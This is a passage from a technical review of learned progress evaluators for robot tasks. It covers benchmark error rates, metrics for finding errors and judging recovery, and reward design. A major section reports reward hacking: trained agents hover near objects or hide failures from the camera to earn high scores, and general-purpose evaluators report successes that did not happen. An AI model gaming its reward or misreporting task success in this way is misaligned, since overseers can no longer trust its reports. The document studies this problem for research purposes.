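| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 4% |
| TOPReward | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 31% |
| VLAC-CUT | 30% | 13% |
| RoboReward | 9% | 69% |
| Robometer | 6% | 90% |

Roughly 90% or more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's wrong decisions are false successes, even though unfinished endings make up less than a fifth of the videos. Robometer has the opposite problem and rarely gives a completed task a score of 90. GPT-5.5 had much the same prompt as the Gemini models, but its error rates for finished and unfinished endings are nearly equal, so general-purpose models do not all overrate failures.

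The fixed threshold exaggerates some of these differences. Robometer's score is an average of the centres of ten bins, so if the bins are equally wide, it cannot exceed 95 out of 100. To reach 90, the model has to put most of its probability in the top bin. RoboReward has only five ratings, and if they are evenly spaced, any rating below 5 misses the threshold. Lower thresholds chosen for each model would accept more completed tasks but also produce more false successes. Robometer's low false-success rate is therefore not evidence that it can recognise an unfinished task.

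If an evaluator using a scale from 1 to 5 misjudges a complete failure, its rating can only be too high, and if it misjudges a complete success, its rating can only be too low. Random ratings would overrate complete failures by 2 points on average and underrate complete successes by the same amount, so overrated failures alone don't show a bias towards high scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash does have this bias, because it hardly ever scores a completed task too low. Robometer has a bias towards low scores, at least relative to the threshold.

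Near misses look most like completed tasks, so they may account for most false successes. Zhai and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because their unfinished endings range from attempts that made things worse to attempts just short of 90. Large errors also occur on attempts that achieved nothing. In the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, TOPReward gave false credit to more than half of these. Mistaking such an attempt for a success produces a much larger error than mistaking a near miss for one.

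Existing data could answer more of this question. Lee and colleagues released RoboRewardBench with the raw answers of the models they tested, so anyone can group the errors by true rating without rerunning the models. The 1,000 RoboArena rollouts would be the best place to start, because they include failures that real policies produced and all come from one type of robot.

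## Can evaluators tell an error from a recovery?

Two trajectories can end at the same completion level after different histories. A robot might drop a cup and perform the placing motion with an empty gripper, or it might drop the cup, reach for it again, miss, and then perform the same motion. The cup ends up on the table both times. An attempt in which the robot drops the cup and recovers also ends at the same level as a clean demonstration. The history matters to a monitor, which has to detect the drop while a person can still help, and to a team filtering training data, which needs to know which part of an attempt to keep.

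An evaluator's score should fall when an error happens, stay low while the robot leaves it uncorrected, and return to its earlier level only if the robot fixes it. RoboValue tests this with matched trajectories that start from the same staged error. In each one, the robot then continues with the error, recovers from it, or tries to recover and fails.

### Finding the moment of the error

Failure-Point Localization (FPL) measures how far the largest fall in the score lies from the true start of the error. Liu and colleagues sample the score five times a second and ignore reversals smaller than a fifth of the trajectory's largest drop. They take the peak just before the largest remaining fall as the estimated start of the error, $\hat{t}$. If the error really starts at time $t$ in a video of length $T$, then

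$$\text{FPL} = \frac{|\hat{t} - t|}{T}$$

so lower is better. If the score never falls, the evaluator gets the largest error possible for that video, which is $\max(t,\, T-t)/T$.

Suppose the cup slips at 8 seconds in a 20-second video, and the score peaks at 9 seconds before falling by 0.3. The FPL is 1/20, or 5%. If the score had also fallen by 0.4 at 4 seconds, perhaps because the arm briefly hid the cup, the FPL would be 4/20, or 20%, because that fall is larger. The FPL would rise even though the evaluator still reacted to the slip. Something similar happened in a real example with RoboFAC, a model trained to answer questions about robot failures. Its score fell close to the true error, but it had fallen further earlier, during normal execution, so its FPL was 45.0%. On the same trajectory, the FPL was 9.9% for Robometer and 2.5% for Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B Preview.

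Flora has the best average of the 17 evaluators tested without a demonstration, at 25.46% (lower is better), followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 29.72%. Only five of the 17 do better than random scores, which get 32.18%. The best result with one demonstration is 26.19%, from the 4B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0.

Even the best averages are weak evidence that an evaluator can locate errors. The constant baseline never falls, so its FPL on each video is $\max(t,\, T-t)/T$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + |t/T - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Its average is 72.40%, so the errors start an average of 22.40% of the video's length away from the midpoint. Always guessing the midpoint, without watching the video, would therefore give an FPL of 22.40%, lower than that of every evaluator in the benchmark. By the same calculation, the midpoint guess also has the lowest FPL with different robots and in altered scenes.

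Some evaluators do much better on particular tasks. The 4B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 averages 9.53% for hanging mugs, and GPT-6.1 Sol ranges from 13.53% for putting bottles in a dustbin to 45.93% for sweeping blocks. Knowing how often each evaluator locates the error to within about a second would help, because an average mixes accurate detections with large misses.

### Following the attempt to repair it

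Trajectory Recovery Reasoning (TRR) checks whether the score moves in the right direction at each stage after an error. Annotators mark when the initial failure begins and ends and, if the robot tries to repair it, when the outcome becomes visible. The required directions are:

| Trajectory | Initial failure | Continued error | Repair attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error continuation | Falls | Does not rise | | |
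| Effective recovery | Falls | | Rises | Rises |
| Ineffective recovery | Falls | | Rises | Falls |

The stages that follow a failed repair end before the robot starts its next subtask, so later progress doesn't affect the result. Annotators also mark the end of the subtask containing the error, so the continued-error stage presumably stops there.

To find the direction, Liu and colleagues compare every pair of sampled scores within the stage. Let $U$ be the sum of all the rises from an earlier score to a later one, and $F$ the sum of all the falls. If the samples are unevenly spaced, each pair counts in proportion to the product of the lengths of time that its two samples represent. The direction is then

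$$D = \frac{U - F}{U + F}$$

A negative $D$ means the score falls overall. For three equally spaced scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the score falls in two pairs, by 0.2 and 0.1, and rises in one, by 0.1, so $D$ is (0.1 − 0.3)/(0.1 + 0.3) = −0.5. Only the sign of $D$ matters, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.10. A trajectory passes only if every stage has the required direction, and TRR is the average pass rate over the three kinds of trajectory.

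The cup model from the earlier example would pass all three. Its score falls when the cup slips and keeps falling as the empty gripper moves away. The score rises as the gripper goes back for the cup, and after that it depends on whether the gripper leaves with the cup. The clock model and the arm model would fail all three at the first stage, because time passes and the arm keeps moving towards the plate while the cup falls.

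### Results on the recovery test

An evaluator that chose each direction by an independent coin flip would pass one in four error continuations, which have two required directions, and one in eight of the other trajectories, which have three. The average is (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8)/3, or about 17%, close to the benchmark's random baseline of 16.83%. The constant and linear baselines get 0 because their scores never fall.

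The table gives the percentage of each kind of trajectory that an evaluator passes. The first two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Evaluator | Error continuation | Effective recovery | Ineffective recovery | TRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 16.67 |
| A score that always falls | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.33 |
| TOPReward-32B | 11.0 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 15.98 |
| Robometer-4B | 24.8 | 29.8 | 19.9 | 24.83 |
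| Flora | 17.1 | 36.2 | 26.2 | 26.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.6 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 28.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23.4 | 42.7 | 31.5 | 32.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 39.7 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 33.80 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B Preview (one-shot) | 27.5 | 50.3 | 38.4 | 38.75 |

RoboFAC has the best zero-shot result and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 has the best one-shot result. However, a score that counted down from 1 to 0 on every trajectory would get 33.33%, because it would pass every error continuation and fail everything else. Only RoboFAC and three versions of Robo-Dopamine beat this baseline. RoboFAC's scores also fall often when nothing is wrong, and its VOC on successful attempts is only 20.44 out of 100, so its advantage may come partly from a tendency to give falling scores.

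The separate columns are more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 pass effective recoveries three to four times as often as coin flips would, so their scores clearly respond to some of what happens. On continued-error stages, only five of the 24 evaluator configurations do better than coin flips, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score rises in about 55% of them. These stages include failures in which the robot makes the right motion with an empty gripper, the kind that a model trained on demonstrations seemed most likely to misjudge.

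Evaluators also often miss the error itself. GPT-6.1 Sol's score falls during 54% to 66% of initial failures, depending on the kind of trajectory, while coin flips would give 50%. This may be because it scores each moment in a separate request, so small random differences between scores could hide a brief slip. Rounding could also hide a small drop, because the model answers in whole percentages and an unchanged score counts as not falling.

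### Rising during an attempt that fails

The most common problem in scoring ineffective recoveries is that the score rises while the robot tries to repair the error but doesn't fall when the attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of stages in which each evaluator's score moves in the required direction.

| Evaluator | Rises during a repair attempt that will fail | Falls once that attempt has failed | Rises once a repair has succeeded |
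|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 73.3 | 28.3 | 79.4 |
| Flora | 53.8 | 41.6 | 89.3 |
| Robometer-4B | 56.8 | 44.5 | 79.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.5 | 48.4 | 89.1 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B Preview (one-shot) | 75.6 | 48.5 | 85.1 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 53.8 | 64.6 | 53.3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's score rises after 89% of successful repairs and at most 52% of failed ones, so it distinguishes between them to some extent. TOPReward-32B's score rises after 79% of successful repairs and at most 72% of failed ones, so it may barely distinguish between them. RoboFAC's score more often falls after a failed repair, but it rises after barely half of the successful ones.

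The robot's movements may explain much of this. In RoboValue's pen-holder task, a robot that fails to pick up a dropped pen repeats the insertion motion with nothing in its gripper, so most of the picture looks like a normal insertion. In another example, Robo-Dopamine 2.0's score fell briefly after the failed repair, then rose again while the error remained. A monitor that checks for sudden drops might have raised an alarm in time, but a method that uses the total change over the stage would have counted the failed repair as progress. Chen and colleagues weight training data by such changes, so a rebound like this could lead a policy to copy the failed repair.

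The evaluators with the highest TRR learned from failures as well as successes. RoboFAC was trained on questions about simulated failures, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 on transitions that include failure and recovery. However, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 also receives a reference demonstration and images from the robot's wrist cameras, where an empty gripper should be easier to see. The comparison therefore can't show whether the training data, the demonstration or the wrist images help. A larger model doesn't reliably help, since TOPReward's TRR falls from 18.73% to 15.98% with the larger of its two underlying models.

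### Does the test demand the right answer?

An evaluator can get a low TRR without having misunderstood the attempt. The test requires the score to rise during a repair attempt, before anyone can see whether it will succeed. A score that reflects how long an expert would still need should rise then, because the gripper is getting closer to the cup, but a count of the subgoals achieved so far should stay flat until the robot has the cup again. An evaluator that uses such a count could so fail every recovery trajectory and get only 33.33%, even if its count were always correct.

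Coarse scores can also miss errors. RoboReward has only five ratings, so its score often stays the same throughout a stage. RoboReward-4B has a TRR of 3.07%, far below what coin flips would get. Its score falls in only about 10% of initial failures, which makes it a poor detector of errors but doesn't mean that it usually treats them as progress.

The staged errors also vary in how much progress they undo. In one real-world task, the robot arranges a tea set, and the errors include dropping the teapot's lid and putting the teapot down partly outside its mat. The score should clearly fall when the robot drops the lid. It is less clear that it should fall when the teapot is misplaced, because the robot has still moved it most of the way to the right place. Such a small misplacement could also be hard to see.

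The technical settings seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues reran each test with four evaluators on a subset of the tasks, changing the sampling rate and one other setting. Pairs of evaluators kept the same ranking in 46 of 48 comparisons for FPL and 46 of 48 for TRR. These reruns didn't vary the choice of required directions, which probably affects the results much more.

### ReSTEP and its progress targets

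In RoboValue, operators make each mistake on purpose, whereas Wang and colleagues' ReSTEP dataset contains mistakes that occurred while people and a policy carried out two real logistics tasks. In the first task, the robot moves a parcel, flips it so that its label faces up, and pushes it away. In the second, it picks up a medicine bottle by suction, turns it so that a camera can read its code, and puts it in a basket. The dataset has 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, and annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames showing errors such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

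Mistakes are much more common when a policy acts than in demonstrations. In the bottle task, 66 of the 959 demonstrations contain mistakes, compared with 179 of the 244 episodes in which a policy acted and an operator stepped in to correct it.

A progress model needs a target for every frame, including the ones with errors. Each stage in ReSTEP covers a fixed share of the task, and the target normally rises evenly within it. During an error, the target falls instead. Suppose the target had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame and had reached $v$ when an error of $L$ frames began. It then falls on each error frame by

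$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

The second term keeps the target from going below 0. Once the error is over, the target rises at a new rate,

$$\alpha^{+} = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{d - c}$$

where $c$ is the frame at which the error ends, $d$ is the frame at which the stage ends, and $B$ is the progress at the end of the stage.

For example, in a task with a single stage of 100 frames, the target rises by 0.01 per frame until the cup slips at frame 45. The error lasts until frame 60, so the target falls from 0.45 to 0.30. It then has to rise by 0.70 in the remaining 40 frames, or 0.0175 per frame. A plain time label would have been 0.60 at frame 60.

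This is a clear improvement on labels that rise through every mistake. But the size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts and how fast the target was rising, not on how much work the error undoes. If a cup slips out of the gripper within five frames, the target falls by 0.05 whether the cup lands next to the plate or rolls to the far side of the table. An empty grasp that lasts 30 frames would lower the target by 0.30. The target also starts to rise again as soon as the marked error ends, even if the robot pauses before going back for the cup. Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy based on the annotations, so matching them closely isn't quite the same as measuring true progress accurately.

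### REMORA and the comparison with SARM

Wang and colleagues also present REMORA, a model that estimates progress while the robot is working. It starts from a network pretrained to control robots and adds a small memory for each camera, which it updates with every frame. The memory lets it use earlier events when the current image is ambiguous. For each frame, it outputs probabilities for 201 progress values between 0 and 1.

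Most models would turn these probabilities into one score by averaging. That can go wrong when the robot's pose could belong to either of two stages. If 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, the average is 0.5, which matches neither. REMORA instead finds the peaks in the probabilities and chooses the one closest to its previous score. If the last score was 0.25, it chooses 0.2. But this rule could be slow to respond to a sudden loss of progress. If the robot drops the cup when the score is 0.8, and the probabilities then peak at both 0.3 and 0.8, the score stays at 0.8 until the peak there disappears.

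Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM, the stage-based progress model for long tasks, by training both on the same targets. Error is the mean absolute difference between score and target, in percentage points, and correlation is the rank correlation between scores and targets.

| Model | Error, parcels | Correlation, parcels | Error, bottles | Correlation, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
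| REMORA using the median instead of peaks | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |

REMORA has a lower error than SARM on both tasks and much smoother scores. But its advantage in accuracy is larger on parcels, where only one of the 196 test episodes contains a mistake. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 do, its error is only 5% lower than SARM's and its correlation is worse. One published example shows REMORA following a drop and recovery more closely than SARM, but there are no separate results for error frames.

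Overall averages are a poor measure of how models score errors in this dataset. A typical bottle episode lasts about 580 frames and a typical error about 55. If a model's score kept rising through such an error, it would be about 0.19 too high by the end of the error, and the gap would close by the end of the stage. Errors occur only about once every three episodes, so by a rough estimate, ignoring them all would add less than one percentage point to a model's average scoring error.

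The same arithmetic makes the benefit of choosing peaks harder to interpret. Choosing peaks reduces the error on bottles from 6.04 to 3.31 points but doesn't help on parcels, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it is especially useful when mistakes make progress ambiguous. Yet error frames make up about 3% of the bottle task. If the test episodes are similar, the median would have to be wrong by almost 0.9 on every error frame for those frames alone to explain the difference. Much of the improvement probably comes from other frames, perhaps including the recoveries that follow errors.

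Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often an evaluator scores a failed attempt as complete. The parcel task has only 18 marked errors, which is too few to compare models on errors. Training on ReSTEP might even encourage the mistake that RoboValue exposes, because the target returns to 1 after every error in the data. A model could learn that a robot reaching for something it has dropped is about to succeed. Liu and colleagues did not test REMORA or SARM on their failed repairs, so their results don't show whether this happens.

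## What happens when an agent is trained on these scores?

Most of the tests described so far use a fixed set of videos, so an error on one video doesn't affect which others the evaluator has to score. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the trajectories itself and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. If the evaluator overrates some kind of failed attempt, the agent will tend to make more attempts of that kind. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high scores without doing the task. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that does so by mistake.

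### Why optimisation makes errors worse

Suppose a beginner policy attempts the cup task. In nearly all attempts, the arm waves about and achieves nothing. In one attempt out of 100, the gripper stops between the camera and the cup, so it looks as if the robot is holding the cup. In one out of 1,000, the robot puts the cup on the plate.

| Attempt | True completion | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
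|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm waves about | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 1% |
| The gripper hides the cup | 0 | 0.90 | 1% | 85% |
| The cup ends up on the plate | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 14% |

The last column comes from a simple model of training, which multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{10s}$, where $s$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Training raises the evaluator's mean absolute error on the policy's attempts from about 0.009 to about 0.77. The evaluator hasn't changed, so the errors $a_k$ in the earlier formula for the mean error, $E = \sum_k w_k a_k$, stay the same, but training shifts the weights $w_k$ towards the attempts that the evaluator overrates.

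The evaluator in this example ranks all three kinds of attempt correctly, so enough training should favour real success. In the simple model, that happens once the 10 in the exponent grows to about 46. A real agent may never reach that point, because once it hides the cup in nearly every attempt, it rarely tries anything else.

Scores that are too low also do harm, but less visibly. If the evaluator doesn't raise the score for a first grasp, training won't reinforce the grasp, and the agent may never learn to lift the cup. The agent then rarely reaches the states that the evaluator scores too low, so its own attempts contain little evidence of the error.

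The agents that Tien and colleagues trained on learned rewards exploited behaviour that those rewards scored too highly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, the reward for an answer about a chart depended only on the answer's format. Training raised the reward 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. Researchers designed that reward by hand, so the result is evidence about optimisation in general, not about expert demonstrations.

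### How scores become rewards

Whether an agent learns to seek an overrated state also depends on how engineers turn scores into rewards. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps. The agent can reach a position near the goal at step 10 and hover there, scoring 0.95 at every later step, or complete the task at step 40, scoring 0.98 at every later step. If the reward is the score itself, hovering earns 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 and completing the task earns 60 × 0.98 = 58.8, not counting rewards from the steps before the agent reaches either state. The agent therefore gets more reward by hovering, even though the evaluator scores the completed task higher.

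If the reward is the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1} - p_t) = p_T - p_0$$

Here $p_t$ is the score at step $t$. If the score starts at 0, hovering earns 0.95 and completing the task earns 0.98, however long each takes. Completing the task now earns more than hovering, but only by 0.03. Suppose the score for hovering varies with the gripper's exact position, with a standard deviation of 0.02. About one position in 15 would then score above 0.98, and an agent tries many positions as it learns.

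Discounting can reverse the result again. The table compares four ways of calculating the reward. In the rows with discounting, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and for simplicity the score jumps from 0 to its final level at step 10 or step 40.

| Reward at each step | Hovering | Completing the task | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 85.5 | 58.8 | Hovering |
| Change in score | 0.95 | 0.98 | Completing |
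| Change in score, with discounting | 0.86 | 0.66 | Hovering |
| $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$, with discounting | 0.348 | 0.359 | Completing |

When the reward is the ordinary change in score, hovering earns a higher discounted return because its reward arrives 30 steps earlier. The form in the last row removes this advantage because its discounted rewards add up to $\gamma^T p_T - p_0$, which includes only the first and last scores.

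The total also depends on the agent's path to completion. If the agent passes through the hovering position at step 10 and keeps a score of 0.95 until it completes the task at step 40, its scores add up to 87.3, slightly more than if it had hovered throughout. So summed scores mainly discourage completion when the agent has to pass through lower-scoring states to get there, for example if it has to back away from the cup to get a better grip. They also discourage completion if the episode ends on success, because the agent then gets no further rewards.

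Many methods limit this problem by adding a reward for true success. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* rewards the fall in predicted distance to the goal and adds a bonus when the task is complete. If the reward in the example were the change in score plus a bonus of 1 for success, completing the task would earn 1.98 and hovering would earn 0.95. If the scores were summed instead, the bonus would have to exceed 26.7 for completing the task to earn more than hovering. The paper found that a time-based progress reward improved learning, but its agents received a reliable signal of success as well as the learned score, so this finding doesn't show how well the learned score would work alone.

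*Event2Reward* adds the form in the last row of the table to the reward that the environment provides:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\,(\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the learned score counts. This technique, called potential-based shaping, can protect strongly against a bad evaluator. If the engineers treat the score after the final step as zero, the added terms come to the same total whatever the agent does. Errors in the evaluator can then slow learning, but they can't make a false success the best plan. This protection requires a true reward from the environment. If the learned score is the only reward, treating the final score as zero gives every plan the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Keeping the final score makes the agent aim for the final state that the evaluator scores highest.

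### A learned score as the only reward

Schroeder and colleagues tested SOLE-R1 in this more demanding setting by training agents on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm, including lifting a cube, opening a drawer and pulling a lever. Each agent began with random actions and received camera images and the state of its own arm. It had no demonstrations, true rewards or signals of success. The reward was SOLE-R1's progress score, cut off at fixed limits and rescaled. The team also tried potential-based shaping but found the plain score sufficient.

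Agents trained with SOLE-R1 as the evaluator reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. With most of the specialised evaluators, agents almost never succeeded outside Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Within Meta-World, Schroeder and colleagues report success rates above 40% on four tasks with Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND. ReWiND had trained on hundreds of Meta-World demonstrations, which probably helped. An evaluator trained largely on demonstrations may therefore be able to guide an agent in a familiar setting but fail elsewhere.

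The success rates come from three training runs per simulated task and one per real-robot task. An attempt counts as successful if the agent achieves the goal at any moment, so an agent that lifts a can and immediately drops it has succeeded at picking it up. This is a lenient test for agents that should learn to maintain success.

The evaluators also worked under different conditions. SOLE-R1 received images from the outside camera and the wrist camera, including the first frame of the attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini received only the previous and current images from the outside camera. Schroeder and colleagues chose this setup because the general-purpose models did best with it on ten simple tasks, so it doesn't seem unfair. But on the real robot, these models took eight or nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1. They therefore gave scores for only 10 of the 20 frames in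 each attempt, which left the agents trained on those scores with less detailed feedback.

Using the plain score as the reward may also have favoured SOLE-R1. An evaluator that gives 80% to a gripper near a drawer handle rewards the agent for every step it spends there, as in the hovering example. SOLE-R1 tends to give such states moderate scores, so the same rule would do less harm. If the team used this rule for every evaluator, rewarding changes in score instead might narrow the gap.

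SOLE-R1's scores helped when training started from an existing policy instead of random actions, but the robot still failed in most attempts. In a cluttered simulated scene with an ambiguous instruction, the scores raised the policy's success rate from 2% to a median of 12%. A reward given only for success produced no improvement there.

### Perceived and true success

To find out why agents failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two quantities for the final policy on each task. Perceived success is the highest progress score that the evaluator gives during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest true reward during an attempt, averaged in the same way. Failures fall into two groups:

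- Reward hacking: perceived success is high and true success is low. The agent has found behaviour that the evaluator overrates.
- Weak signals: both are low. The evaluator recognises that the agent is failing, but its scores don't help the agent improve.

Agents trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, while those trained on SOLE-R1's scores failed mostly because the signal was weak. For example, an agent might keep tapping a drawer handle while the score stayed low and nearly flat. It then has to succeed by luck before it can learn anything. If random behaviour opens the drawer once in 2,000 attempts, an agent with 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of opening it at least once.

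Weak signals are usually preferable to reward hacking, because low scores show that training isn't working. A reward-hacking agent appears to be doing well until somebody checks what the robot is actually doing.

Perceived success is sensitive to noise because it uses the highest score. If an evaluator's errors on 20 frames are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest error will average about 19 points. Perceived success can therefore be fairly high with a noisy evaluator before the agent has learned to exploit it. Measuring perceived success for the random starting policy too would show how much of it came from training.

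Schroeder and colleagues also watched 100 rollouts and assigned each failure to a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
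| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini models often reported success when the images contradicted it. They mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or an object near the gripper for one in it. The Gemini prompt asked for a conservative estimate whenever the model was unsure, so a warning in the prompt evidently doesn't prevent these errors. SOLE-R1 more often missed real events, such as a button press between two scored frames.

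These percentages are only a rough guide. If the 100 rollouts were split evenly among the four models, 9% and 42% would be about two and ten rollouts. The team that built SOLE-R1 also did the labelling, and some categories overlap. For example, a case where the gripper hides an object could be labelled as a partly hidden object or as a false report of success, depending on the score.

### Training the evaluator without failures

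Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 on near-expert trajectories only. The full model's training data includes simulated failures and recoveries, which the team made by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations. The team left these out of the near-expert version's data but kept successful videos with some parts reversed. The evaluator learns from the reversed parts that progress can fall, so the experiment tests whether it also needs examples of failures that don't look like a success played backwards.

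Both versions started from the same pretrained network and used the same training procedure and amount of compute. The team then reran all the reinforcement-learning tasks with the same settings. This seems to be the most direct controlled test so far of whether an agent can more easily exploit an evaluator trained on expert behaviour.

The expert-only version produced substantially more reward hacking. Agents learned to hover near the target object, line the gripper up with it, or hide their failure from the camera. Where they had failed tasks with low perceived success, they now tended to fail with high perceived success. The reward hacking was usually less extreme than with GPT-5 or Gemini.

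The paper shows the result only as points on a chart, with no figures for the size of the effect. According to the appendix, the team calculated what share of failures came from reward hacking, but the text gives neither these shares nor the success rates for the expert-only version. The direction of the effect supports the theoretical argument that demonstrations do not constrain an evaluator's scores for failures. But without figures for each training run, it is hard to judge how much of the change could be due to chance.

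Two other versions help to interpret the result.

| Removed from training | Main effect on failures |
|---|---|
| Simulated failures and recoveries | More reward hacking |
| General data on spatial relations and changes between images | More reward hacking |
| Written reasoning before each score | More failures from weak signals |

The version without general spatial data kept all the simulated failures, yet agents exploited it more too. Removing any large and varied part of the training data might therefore make an evaluator easier to exploit. A better control would replace the simulated failures with an equal number of extra demonstrations, to keep the amount of robot data the same. But the behaviour agents discovered suggests that failures have a specific benefit. Schroeder and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs them to separate similar-looking states, such as touching an object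 and holding it.

Such states often belong to neighbouring completion levels, so a test stratified by level could reveal the weakness before any agent trains on the scores. Perceived and true success are averaged over a whole task, so they don't show which levels an evaluator confuses. An agent stuck at a perceived success of 80% might be touching an object without holding it, or holding it without bringing it to the target.

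### Replication and newer models

All of these results come from the team that developed SOLE-R1, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. *RARM* (2026) describes a partly similar experiment, in which agents learned nine simulated tasks from scratch with GVL, Robometer and other evaluators. The experiment used five training runs, more than Schroeder and colleagues did, but every agent also received the true success signal, so it can't show what happens when an agent has only the learned score.

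The general-purpose models in the comparison are also out of date. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reward model for long robot tasks, uses GPT-6 Astra as its example of a leading general-purpose model. GPT-5's result on 7 tasks is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do. Newer models may still be exploitable. In the recovery tests by Liu and colleagues, the score from GPT-6.1 Sol rose after up to half of the failed repairs, and an agent could learn to produce more of the failures that raise the score. The age of the general-purpose models matters less for the expert-only comparison, which is between two versions of SOLE-R1.

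Cao and colleagues also provide some evidence that more accurate scores lead to better policies. They compared four reward models by their error on 50 tasks that their own model had not trained on, then used each one to train policies on two tasks. Models with lower error produced policies with equal or higher success rates on both tasks. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that testing on recorded videos can help a team choose which evaluators to try.

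Those policies learned offline, from attempts the team had already recorded. An offline agent can't try out new behaviour to see what scores well, so it has fewer chances to discover an evaluator's errors. The same ranking might not hold if the agents collected their own data. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of progress rewards that an accurate evaluator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. For example, an evaluator that scores every state at half its true progress is badly calibrated, but rewards based on changes in its score are still positive when the agent makes progress and negative when it loses progress.

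### Evidence from outside robotics

Expert-trained evaluators can also work well as the only reward in video games. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator on expert game videos to put shuffled frames in order of progress. Every 15 steps, the agent's reward was the rank correlation between the evaluator's ordering of its recent frames and their real order, which is in effect VOC. On three levels of the puzzle game Catrap, agents succeeded in 100%, 72% and 32% of attempts, compared with 50%, 7% and 20% for agents rewarded only for finishing the level. In a Kirby game, however, the learned reward led to 7% success and the true reward to 40%. With very short windows, the learned reward also kept rewarding a trajectory that went back and forth without progress, and in simulated robot tasks it sometimes gave high scores to plausible attempts that failed.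 Maksyuta and colleagues don't break their results down by completion level, and no other study outside robotics seems to either.

Evidence from language models suggests that adding failures to the training data once may not be enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a language model trained only on scores for the steps of its answers began to give empty or very short replies after about 30 rounds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that after a reward model was retrained on outputs showing how an earlier policy had exploited it, the next policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways. These reward models did not learn from expert demonstrations alone, so the results don't show how much expert-only training adds to the problem. But a robot evaluator could well have the same problem, since failures collected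 from one policy may not include those the next policy discovers.

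## Can altered expert demonstrations stand in for failures?

Most teams have many expert demonstrations and few failures, so some alter the demonstrations to resemble failures. They play part of a video backwards, add random actions in a simulator, cut a video short or pair it with a different instruction. A related approach is to make a simulated robot fail on purpose. These methods improve evaluators, but much of the evidence comes from tests on the same kinds of artificial failure. Two teams also compared results with and without the altered videos on rollouts from trained policies, and one found a clear benefit while the other found none.

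### Playing part of a demonstration backwards

To train ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues pick a random frame $i$ of a successful video, play the preceding $k$ frames in reverse, where $k$ is also random, and drop the rest of the video. The evaluator receives the sequence

$$o_1, \dots, o_i,\; o_{i-1}, \dots, o_{i-k}$$

Each frame keeps its label from the original video. If the original has $T$ frames, the label rises to $i/T$ and then falls to $(i-k)/T$.

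Suppose the gripper grasps the cup at frame 30 of a 100-frame demonstration. With $i = 30$ and $k = 15$, the gripper closes on the cup, opens again and backs away, while the label rises to 0.30 and then falls to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues compare a video like this to a robot that tries to grasp a cup and drops it. With $i = 60$, the gripper carries the cup part of the way back toward its starting place.

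For SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues reverse stretches in the middle of real videos. Starting at frame $q$, they replace $w$ frames with the $w$ frames ending at $q$, in reverse order. Each frame again keeps its original label. In a 101-frame demonstration with $q = 61$ and $w = 10$, the label falls from 0.60 to 0.51 over ten frames. If the rest of the video is unchanged, the next frame is number 71, labelled 0.70, so the robot seems to jump forward. Some videos contain several reversals, or reversals within reversals.

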